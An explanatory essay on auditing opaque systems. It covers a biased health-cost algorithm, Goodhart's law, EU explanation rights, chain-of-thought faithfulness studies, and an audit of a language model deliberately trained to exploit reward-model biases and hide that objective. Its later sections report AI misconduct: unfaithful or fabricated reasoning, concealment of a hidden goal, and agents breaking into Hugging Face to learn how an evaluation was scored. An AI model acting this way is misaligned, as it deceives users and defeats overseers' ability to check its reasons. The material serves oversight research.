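Suppose Anna and Ruth each have five chronic conditions. Proper care costs $2,000 a year per condition, so each of them needs $10,000 of care a year. Anna gets nearly all of it and costs $9,500, which understates her need by $500. Ruth can't easily take time off work to see specialists and costs $7,700, which understates her need by $2,300. An algorithm that predicts cost perfectly gives them scores of $9,500 and $7,700. If the programme takes everyone above $9,000, Anna gets a place and Ruth does not. Ruth would have to develop a sixth condition, raising her predicted cost to $9,700, to qualify.

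A larger network or more training data would not help Ruth, since the predictions in this example are already perfect. Hiding race from the algorithm would not help her either. The real algorithm was not given race, and the spending it was trained to predict already differed between the groups.

### What a different target achieved

Obermeyer and colleagues tested how much the choice of target mattered by training three new models the same way on two thirds of the data and testing them on the remaining third. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted only the avoidable costs of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

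| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was reasonably good at finding patients who would score highly on the other two measures, so a developer could have defended any of these targets. But the share of Black patients almost doubled from the first target to the last.

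When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed the target to an index that combined health with cost, keeping the inputs and the training method the same. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. In 2019 they planned to include such improvements in a later version of the product.

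A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy for health needs. A patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed diabetes, so the new target could still understate the needs of people with the least access to care. It should understate them less than spending does, because a condition counts once a doctor records it, even if the patient then receives little treatment.

Doctors who reviewed the patients corrected little of the disparity. Of the patients who enrolled in the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the health system had enrolled the same share of patients from each band of scores but picked them at random, the figure would have been 18.3%, and if it had picked those with the worst predicted health in each band, 26.9%. A doctor considering one patient at a time cannot easily notice that Black patients tend to be sicker than others with the same score, because seeing the pattern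 requires comparing many patients.

### A fault that fits in one line

The developers trained the algorithm to predict next year's spending, but the programme needed a prediction of next year's illness. The researchers discovered the disparity using scores and health records, and explained it using the algorithm's inputs and objective. Neither their analysis nor the repair depended on reading the algorithm's parameters.

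This is evidence against the claim that complexity is the main obstacle to checking AI systems. If the developers had instead trained a readable additive model, like the one Caruana and colleagues built for pneumonia, on the same target, its graphs would probably have shown that more diagnoses, more medicines and higher past spending all raise a patient's score, and none of this would have looked strange to a doctor. The asthma graph stood out because it contradicted medical knowledge, but a model that predicts spending correctly might have no graph that does.

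The choice of cost was also visible to experts in the field, and many who knew of it judged the algorithm by how accurately it predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues note that the Society of Actuaries had evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, on that basis. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies had developed similar tools. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the model would have passed conventional tests of validity, because cost is a reliable measure of how much care people use. Those tests do not check whether use is a fair stand-in for need when some groups have less access to care.

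A defender of the black box critique could answer that these researchers had exceptional access. Obermeyer and colleagues agree that without the training data, the objective and the prediction method, outsiders can only guess why a disparity arises. But commercial secrecy, not complexity, usually keeps outsiders from getting them.

Others could check this algorithm because its developers had written down its objective and hospitals kept records to test it against. Complexity matters more when training may have given a system objectives that nobody wrote down, as in the language model audit discussed later. Researchers might then have to look for those objectives in the model's behaviour or inside the model.

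### Why pushing harder on a proxy can make it worse

Health systems ranked patients by cost because cost usually rises with illness. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart warned that such a regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", a line that *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) gives the form of Goodhart's law that is now better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

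*Embedded Agency*, which is about the theory of AI agents, lists four ways this can happen, following work by Manheim and Garrabrant.

- In the regressional case, the proxy is an imperfect guide to the goal, so the highest scorers owe part of their position to error. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest person in a city is probably not its best player.
- In the extremal case, a relationship that holds over the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes.
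- In the causal case, raising the proxy does nothing for the goal. Ordering extra scans for a patient makes them more expensive without making them any sicker.
- In the adversarial case, people learn how the proxy works and exploit it. If a clinic knew that spending earned its patients places, it could bill for more.

The cost algorithm only partly fits Goodhart's law. Spending understated Black patients' needs before anyone used it to rank them, and Obermeyer and colleagues do not report that anyone was gaming the scores. However, the programme automatically selected only the top 3% of patients, and selection that strict can produce poor results even when a proxy is accurate for almost everyone.

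Choosing fewer patients from the top of a spending ranking can raise their average spending while lowering their average need. Suppose another programme ranks 10,000 patients by last year's spending, and their lasting need for care is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Spending matches need exactly for 9,900 of them. The other 100, a random 1%, had accidents with such large bills that they rank above everyone else. The accidents did not change their lasting needs, which average 50. The top 1,000 patients have an average need of about 91. The average falls to about 75 for the top 200, because half of them are accident patients, and to 50 for the top 100, the same as would be expected if the programme chose patients at random.

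How bad this gets depends on how common very large errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple model in which a measure equals the goal plus a random error. If the errors follow a bell curve, where very large ones are extremely rare, Goodhart's law has only a very weak effect. But if large errors are common enough compared with large values of the goal, a higher score predicts a worse result among the top scorers. The accident patients follow this pattern. A developer who confirms that a proxy correlates with the goal across the whole population will not learn whether it still does among the top scorers.

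*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* adds that the correlation is only a first check, and that people should track the goal itself as selection becomes stricter. In the best case, the goal rises to its maximum along with the proxy. In the weak form of the law, it levels off below its maximum, and in the strong form it falls to its minimum.

Selecting patients from a list is a mild kind of optimisation, because the list is fixed. Training can also search for new ways to behave that score well. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies this for systems that learn from rewards, and explains the danger with geometry. For example, a walker might want to travel 60 degrees east of north but have a compass that can only point north, so they use distance north as a proxy for progress. At first, each metre walked north also takes the walker half a metre in the intended direction.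 The walker then meets a fence that runs 60 degrees west of north. Following the fence that way still gains half a metre of north for every metre walked, but loses half a metre in the intended direction.

The fence represents the limits of what the system can do. Early in training, a system can often improve on both the proxy and the goal. Once it reaches a limit, it can only gain on the proxy by giving up something else, which may be the part of the goal that the proxy leaves out. With more training pressure, the system tends to meet limits that are closer to perpendicular to the direction in which the proxy increases. A smaller disagreement between proxy and goal is then enough for further gains on the proxy to harm the goal. A proxy that worked well for a weak system may therefore fail for a stronger one trained on the same objective. This is one reason to worry about training language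 models on human approval.

### Secrecy and the right to an explanation

Few people whom a company scores ever learn what the score measures. European data protection law gives them some right to find out. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The company told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. It argued that the rest was a trade secret. The court ruled that people in her position can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Companies must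 explain even complex systems. It might be enough to tell the person how far different data about them would have changed the result.

A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that national law cannot rule out access in advance whenever a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian provision generally did. Such an explanation could have told a patient of the American programme that higher medical spending would have raised their score, which might have led them to ask why the score depended on spending. It would not have revealed the difference between Black and white patients, because finding that difference requires many people's records.

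Courts have since applied the right to an explanation differently. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that in November 2025 a court in Wiesbaden ruled against SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA had failed to explain which factors and weights produced the 85.96% score of a consumer whose loan application a lender then rejected. In June 2026, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), interpreted the right more narrowly, holding that it applies only to a score behind a specific automated decision that significantly affected the person. It was not enough that a shop might have relied on the score. This could exclude people who suspect that a score counted against them but cannot show it.

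The rules are still changing. Germany's first comprehensive law on scoring was due to apply from November 2026, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a briefing by vzbv, the German federation of consumer organisations. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that EU member states agreed in October on a proposal that would let companies treat some requests for personal data as excessive if they can show abusive intent.

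SCHUFA has introduced a simpler score. PwC Legal reports that it uses only 12 factors, including the consumer's age and the number of recent credit enquiries, and that SCHUFA made explainability one of its guiding principles. This is close to what Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions, and should make it much easier to tell people why they received a low score. Only a comparison of scores with repayment records could show whether equally reliable borrowers get similar scores.

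## Language models' accounts of their own reasoning

Credit bureau staff have to write the explanation of a credit score, but a language model can produce an explanation of its own answer on request. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic compared one such explanation with the computation that produced the answer. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

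Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that the model used a different method, with two paths running in parallel. One path estimated the sum at about 92. The other used only the last digits and a memorised fact that 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The sum was right and a teacher would have accepted the explanation, so a reader had no reason to doubt either. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from text in which people describe how they add, but learned to add separately, through training that favoured whatever gave the right number.

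### How the researchers traced the sum

Claude 3.5 Haiku has two main kinds of layers. Attention layers move information from one position in the text to another, and the layers between them process the information at each position. The units in the processing layers are hard to interpret because a single unit usually responds to many unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-stage way around this.

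The researchers first build a *replacement model*. They train a second network to reproduce the output of the processing layers from a much larger set of units, called features. The training objective has two parts:

loss = reconstruction error + penalty for having many features active

The penalty pushes the network to use few features at a time, and each feature then often corresponds to something people can name, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. For a smaller research model, the best replacement predicted the same next fragment of text as the original on only half of the test prompts. The researchers therefore add corrections for each prompt they study, so that the two outputs match exactly. Nobody can interpret these corrections, but their size shows how much the features leave unexplained.

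The next stage is an *attribution graph*, a diagram of which features influenced which others on one prompt. The researchers hold the attention layers' behaviour fixed, so that each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier ones:

contribution of A to B = (activity of A) × (weight of the link from A to B)

The full graph can have millions of links. By default the researchers remove about nine tenths of its nodes, which reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about a fifth. They then label the remaining features by looking at what activates them. For arithmetic, they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature. A feature that is active whenever one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 is easy to label.

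The graph describes the replacement, which might reach the same answer in a different way from the original. The researchers therefore finish with an *intervention* on the original model, reversing the activity of a group of features during a run to see what changes. When they did this to the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98. The sum stayed roughly the same size, but its last digit became the one that 9 plus 9 would give. When they suppressed "ends in 9", the model answered 91, although 6 plus 6 would have given a last digit of 2, so they warn against reading too much into the exact digits. Suppressing the rough-size features did not affect the last-digit path. These results support the existence of two paths, though the graph may omit other parts of the computation.

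The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried. They published the successful cases and say that even these explain only a small fraction of what the model does. The graphs also don't show why the attention layers move a particular piece of information. The work shows that people can follow some of the computation inside a large model, which critics often describe as impossible, but it took a team of specialists to explain how the model did a simple sum.

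### Reasoning written before the answer

The model explained the sum after giving its answer, so the explanation could not have influenced the answer. A chain of thought, the text a language model writes as its reasoning before it answers, can influence the answer because the model takes everything it has already written as input for the next fragment of text. It can write down an intermediate result and use it later, which allows longer computations than a single pass through its layers. A chain of thought is therefore more likely than a later explanation to record how the model reached its answer. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for the degree to which a stated explanation reflects what produced the answer.

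Lindsey and colleagues compared three of Claude 3.5 Haiku's chains of thought with graphs of its internal computation. In the first, the model was finding the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it computing the square root of 64, as its text stated. The second problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had no calculator, and the graph showed only a guess. In the third, the researchers gave the same problem but added that the user had already worked out an answer of 4. The model's next step after finding the cosine would be to multiply it by 5, and the graph showed the model dividing 4 by 5 to get the 0.8 it wrote as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's reasoning changed to arrive at the new one.

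In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that for a chain of thought to be faithful, changing a step should affect the conclusion, the conclusion should depend on the reasoning given, and the text should mention every important cause. They treat sound reasoning as a looser requirement, because a model can reason badly and report it accurately. They don't expect the text to describe every internal calculation. In one of their examples, a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12. It miscalculates the third side as 16, then reaches the right total of 30 by using the correct value of 13, which did not come from the written calculation and which the model does not explain.

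Researchers often overlook such cases. Barez and colleagues used a language model to sort 1,000 papers about chain of thought from 2024 and 2025, and judged that 217 of them, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, relied on the chain of thought as a true account of how a model worked.

### Putting a hint in the question

Tracing a model's internals is slow, so most studies of faithfulness use a simpler experiment. The researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They then ask the question again with a hint that points to another option, such as a remark that a professor favours C. If the model switches to C, the hint has probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. The result is a rate:

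faithfulness rate = (switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) ÷ (all switched answers)

Barez and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts with the options arranged so that the right choice was always in the same position, for example B. The models often followed the pattern, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. Their explanations gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

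These models predate "reasoning models", which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, notes that the unfaithful chains, which left out the hint, were longer than the faithful ones, so brevity does not seem to explain the omissions. Although these rates are low, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than other models do.

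Young repeated the experiment on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The text hints changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4 classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and had almost no relation to model size. The table shows five of the models. Its second column comes from a different classifier, which searched for key phrases and passed unclear cases to a panel of three models. The last two columns come from a simple keyword search.

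| Model | Reasoning acknowledges hint (Claude Sonnet 4) | Reasoning acknowledges hint (second classifier) | Keyword in reasoning | Keyword in final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

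DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in the earlier study. Young gives three likely reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since, and the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. The two classifiers' rates for Qwen3.5-27B also differ by 30 percentage points on the same texts. A single faithfulness rate therefore depends as much on the test as on the model. Comparisons between models within one study are more reliable, although using a different classifier would also change the ranking in this table.

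The gap between the chains of thought and the final answers is too large for such differences to explain. Averaged over the 12 models, the hint's keywords appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Someone who read only GPT-OSS-120B's final answer would never have learned of the hint.

The rate of acknowledgement also depended on the kind of hint. The models' reasoning acknowledged 79.4% of the influential hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, and 77.7% of those that revealed what an automatic grader expected. The rate was 53.9% for a professor's opinion and 35.5% for a false reminder that the model had chosen the answer before. Young cites a similar result by Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this pattern holds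 more widely, a chain of thought exposes rule-breaking more reliably than ordinary deference to a user, which is probably the more common problem.

### Does leaving out a hint make reasoning unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that these experiments confuse an unfaithful account with an incomplete one. Any short text about a computation spread over so many units must leave things out. They ran the hint experiment on three small models (three to eight billion parameters). For every model, task and hint, at least 80% of the chains of thought were unfaithful by the usual standard.

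They then applied two other tests to the chains that had failed. The first replaces the whole chain with three dots. A chain passes if the answer changes, because that means the text was contributing something. In many settings, more than 20% of the failed chains passed, and in one as many as 60% did. The second test uses further training to remove one reasoning step from the model's parameters, and a chain passes if the model's answer changes. For one model, at least half of the failed chains that the researchers could test this way passed.

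Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains of thought for each question. They reasoned that if a model leaves the hint out only because it has to be selective, some of the other chains should mention it. This happened when the hint was a professor's opinion. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned the hint came close to 90%. When the hint was hidden in formatting or in data about the question, it was mentioned far less, and extra samples made little difference.

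The 90% figure can mislead because a user normally sees one chain, not 16. If each chain independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 would mention it is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. A model can therefore score very well on this measure while leaving out the hint in about seven of every eight chains.

A more convincing part of the objection is that a chain of thought can carry some of the hint's influence to the answer without mentioning the hint, as a statistical analysis showed. In such cases, the hint changes which arguments the model writes down, and those arguments then change the answer, so the text isn't merely a story added afterwards. But a reader still can't tell that the professor's remark prompted those arguments. Barez and colleagues accept that hint experiments can overstate the problem, but reply that any notable amount of unfaithfulness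 is dangerous when people rely on the text. For a doctor or a judge, leaving out the decisive influence would matter whatever we called the omission.

### When the written steps do the work

A chain of thought could also mislead by continuing after the model has settled on an answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They stopped each chain of thought at many points and tried to predict the final answer in three ways. The first used a probe, a small classifier given only the model's internal values. The second interrupted the model and made it answer at once. In the third, another language model read the text so far and reported which answer the text indicated, if any.

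On fairly easy questions that mostly require recalling facts, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice well from the start, but the reader could not until much later. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together. The researchers measured how differently the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easy questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so that model showed some mismatch even on the hard questions.

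Boppana and colleagues call the early-settled reasoning performative. That word may overstate the evidence, since the later text could still give good reasons for the answer. But the experiment shows that the model hardly needed that text, because stopping it once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the text on the easy questions and 30% on the hard ones, with similar accuracy. Some of the signs of hesitation were real, however. Passages that reconsidered or reversed an earlier step appeared almost only in responses where the probe also found large shifts in the model's belief about the answer.

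Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, tested directly whether models use what they write. The models had to track four letters in four boxes through a series of swaps, writing down all the positions after each swap. Because every correct step is known, Xin could replace a correct step with a wrong arrangement and see what the model did next.

For example, suppose the boxes hold A, B, C, D, and the model must swap boxes 1 and 2, then boxes 2 and 3. The correct arrangement is B, A, C, D after the first swap and B, C, A, D after the second. Suppose someone then changes the first written step to C, A, B, D. If the model relies on that step, it will finish with C, B, A, D. If it has worked out the positions internally and doesn't use the written steps, it should still finish with B, C, A, D.

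The smallest Qwen3 model tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, followed the altered step 16% to 18% of the time, while the largest, with 14 billion, did so 97% to 100% of the time. Part of the difference is because small models can't do the task and so don't follow any of the steps. But when Xin counted only problems where the model's own steps had been correct, the larger models still relied more on the written steps. None of the capable models working without written steps did better than chance on problems with four or more swaps.

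This seems to conflict with a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues, who found that on many tasks larger models depend less on their chains of thought. This is probably because some of those tasks did not require written steps. Larger models can answer more questions directly, which makes the written steps unnecessary, as they were for the easy questions in *Reasoning Theater*. When a task is too long to do without writing, the model has to do the computation in its text. Xin's models are tiny by current standards, and shuffling letters is an artificial task, but in both 2026 studies faithfulness depended heavily on whether the model needed to write.

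Models that rely on their written reasoning can also carry its errors forward. In the box experiment, no model corrected the false step and returned to the right arrangement more than 6% of the time. The written reasoning can also omit a hint that influenced its first step, even when the model depends on every step.

### Do explanations help people predict a model?

Many people ask for an explanation because they want to know what a system will do in the next case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this into a test. They gave a model a short description of, say, a patient, and asked whether the patient had heart disease and why. A second model, the predictor, then had to guess how the first would answer for a similar patient who differed in one or two details. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of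 the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the gain is 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or 25%. An explanation that makes predictions worse has a negative gain.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped on average, with gains between 11% and 37%, which correspond to improvements in accuracy of about 4 to 11 percentage points. The average gain by subject ranged from 6.0% for moral dilemmas to 42.8% for predictions of diabetes.

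An explanation might help predictors simply because it is sensible, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for the Gemma 3 family. Models' own explanations helped more in all five families, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some special access to how they reach their answers. But the difference was small, and another model's guess at the reasons provided most of the gain.

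Some explanations were also far worse than the average, with between 5% and 15% so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that it was following a principle of not actively intervening. The problem with this explanation became clear only when the researchers swapped the men and women. GPT-5.2 then chose to swerve, although anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would let the car continue.

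The heart disease and diabetes questions resemble decisions that people might want to check, which makes this test more practical than one based on planted hints. It also remains useful as models improve, whereas Mayne and colleagues point out that newer models follow hints less often, leaving fewer switched answers to study. However, a good average gain does little to help someone judge a single explanation, because nothing in the text shows whether it is one of the misleading ones.

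### Testing the tests

All these experiments measure faithfulness indirectly. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) observes that faithfulness has no gold standard, because nobody has a full record of a model's real reasoning to compare with the text. Human judges don't solve this, since they can't see the real reasoning either.

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reviews the main kinds of measure and finds a weakness in each. Hint experiments may penalise a text for being short. Tests that remove a reasoning step from a model's parameters may damage the model more generally. One group found that removing irrelevant or scrambled text could also change the scores substantially. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses a newer approach, which compares a particular chain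 of thought with evidence from the model's internal computation. That comparison is closest to what people want to know, but the evidence covers only part of the computation, as it did in the addition example.

Sun tried training models to do better on one measure of faithfulness and found that the improvements did not carry over consistently to other measures. If the measures all imperfectly captured the same property, improving one should usually improve the others. A developer who reports that a model's faithfulness has gone up may therefore have improved only a single proxy, with the risks Goodhart's law describes.

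Researchers have begun to check the measures themselves. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) used an outside criterion to predict which of two models would be more faithful, then tested whether several new measures ranked them in the same order. All of the measures detected a difference between the models, but one reversed the order. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2026) chose a stricter comparison. According to Sun, they built tasks in which the model's output reveals which intermediate computations must have taken place, so each measure can be tested against a known truth. Xin's box problems work in a similar way. However, a measure might succeed on such tasks and fail on a medical question, where no one knows what the intermediate steps should be.

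### Finding faults in the written reasoning

A reader can sometimes catch mistakes or misconduct even when the text is unfaithful. The silent correction in the triangle problem is unfaithful, but a careful reader will notice that 16 became 13. A faithful text may also be too difficult for its reader to judge. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should test faithfulness separately from monitorability, which they define as whether a given reader can use the text to detect a particular problem more accurately than a simple baseline would.

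The first case study used models that looked for security flaws in computer code. In one model, the researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with identifying a flaw. Removing it changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random patterns. This is modest evidence that the stated reasoning was connected to the answer. A panel of three language models then judged whether each analysis was correct, partially correct or incorrect. Although the panel was given the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and the right answer, it chose the right label only 42% of the time. Labelling every analysis correct would have scored 53%.

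Across the three models in the study, the panel recognised only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. In one that the panel unanimously accepted, a model claimed that certain characters in a text would make a program reserve too little memory. Two human reviewers rejected the claim because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same character, so the program would reserve enough. The panel had the full reasoning but lacked the skill to find the fault, and this lack of skill is the second of Burrell's three sources of opacity.

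In the second case study, a reader correctly judged, on a small set of cases, whether a hint about an authority's opinion had changed a model's answer. But a rule that used only the final answers did equally well, so the result did not show that the chain of thought added anything. Seven kinds of internal analysis also failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the behaviour. Li and colleagues therefore recommend that developers who credit a chain of thought with exposing a fault compare readers who have the text with readers who have only the answers or actions.

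Written reasoning can still help investigators understand what a system was trying to do. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning and concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how an evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

Developers can lose this source of evidence through their own training methods. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, warn that penalising particular content in a model's written reasoning can teach the model to omit it while still behaving the same way.

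This evidence may also become scarcer as models need to write down less of their reasoning. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a warning of "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". OpenAI also disclosed that the model could complete a much larger set of tasks without any chain of thought. Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models, though it considered the reasoning still legible and informative. Xin's small models had to write down every swap, which left a record anyone could check line by line. If a model can do the same work internally, it leaves only its answer, and anyone who wants to know how it reached that answer has to rely on tools like the attribution graph.

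## The audit of a language model trained with a concealed objective

A language model, unlike the cost algorithm, may acquire an objective that nobody wrote down. For example, if developers reward answers that graders like, the model may learn to do whatever graders seem to like, even when this is bad for the user. Its chain of thought may not reveal this objective, especially if training has also taught the model to deny it.

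An alignment audit checks whether a model has objectives or habits that its developers do not want. It is hard to know how well audits work, because when auditors find nothing, they may have missed something or there may have been nothing to find. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, addressed this problem by training a model to have a concealed objective and asking teams to investigate the model without telling them what the objective was.

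### How the researchers planted the objective

People cannot rate every answer a language model writes during training, so developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict human ratings. They then train the language model to earn high scores from the reward model. These scores only approximate human approval, and the language model can learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

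Marks and colleagues started with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in the addition example. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model learned its objective. It first trained on documents about a nonexistent academic paper, supposedly by a group at the University of Oxford. The paper listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly shared. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, but others could hurt people, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases.

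Marks and colleagues held back the other five biases to test what the model had learned. A model that had picked up only 47 separate habits would not be expected to show five more, whereas one that had learned to do whatever reward models favour should show them too, because its training documents described them. They found that the model did exploit biases they had never rewarded.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights. They rewarded the model for exploiting five of ten biases, and wrote 100 prompts for each of the ten. The rewards made the model exploit the other five more often too. It had read documents about all ten and might have copied a few biases directly from them, but that would not explain the increase after the later training. The model generalised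 less well when the researchers only trained it to imitate high-scoring answers, instead of training it on comparisons between good and bad answers.

One of the invented biases gave the model a reason to hide its objective. According to the documents, reward models give extremely low scores to answers that admit a model's behaviour might come from flaws in its training. Sheshadri and colleagues reinforced this by having another model try to extract confessions, then training the model to prefer answers that hid the objective over answers that revealed it. Before this stage, the model explained under questioning that it recommended films because reward models scored such recommendations highly. Afterwards, it said only that they were valuable suggestions. Its confession rate fell almost to zero, even when the questioner already knew the objective.

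### How three of the four teams found it

Four teams investigated the original model. The three that could examine its weights and training data discovered its objective, while the fourth, which could only talk to it, did not. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, inspecting the model's internal activity and finding prompts that got around the concealment.

Such prompts work by taking the model out of its usual role of answering questions. An auditor can have it write the user's next message, or continue a passage that describes the assistant in the third person. Sheshadri and colleagues note that these methods revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original model. Even at 1.2%, an auditor who took 100 samples would have about a 70% chance of at least one revealing answer, though they would still have to recognise it. On the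 replica, both methods almost always failed after the concealment training.

Searching the training data was more direct, because the documents about the Oxford paper described the biases the model was exploiting. An objective that arose by accident would probably leave no such description. The data might contain thousands of answers that encouraged the objective, but an auditor would have to notice what they had in common.

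### Describing a layer's activity with a few features

To inspect the model's internal activity, auditors used a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites the activity of one layer, which is a long list of numbers, as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

activity ≈ b + a1 × d1 + a2 × d2 + a3 × d3 + ...

Here b is a fixed list of numbers. Each d is a feature, another fixed list with as many numbers as the layer's activity. Each a is zero or positive and measures how active its feature is. For any fragment of text, almost all the a's are zero. The features in the addition example came from a similar method that trains a network to reproduce what a layer computes, whereas a sparse autoencoder only has to describe the activity at one point.

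A sparse autoencoder is itself a small neural network, which learns its dictionary from the activity that a large amount of text produces. In the standard version, its loss is:

loss = sum of (activity − reconstruction)² + λ × (a1 + a2 + a3 + ...)

The first term is the reconstruction error, summed over every number in the list. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Researchers also fix the length of each feature, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the a's tiny and the d's enormous.

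Suppose a layer's activity is two numbers, (3, 4), and the dictionary contains the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could describe the activity as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), where the a's add up to 7, or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8), where the only a is 5. Both descriptions are exact, so the penalty favours the second, which uses a single feature.

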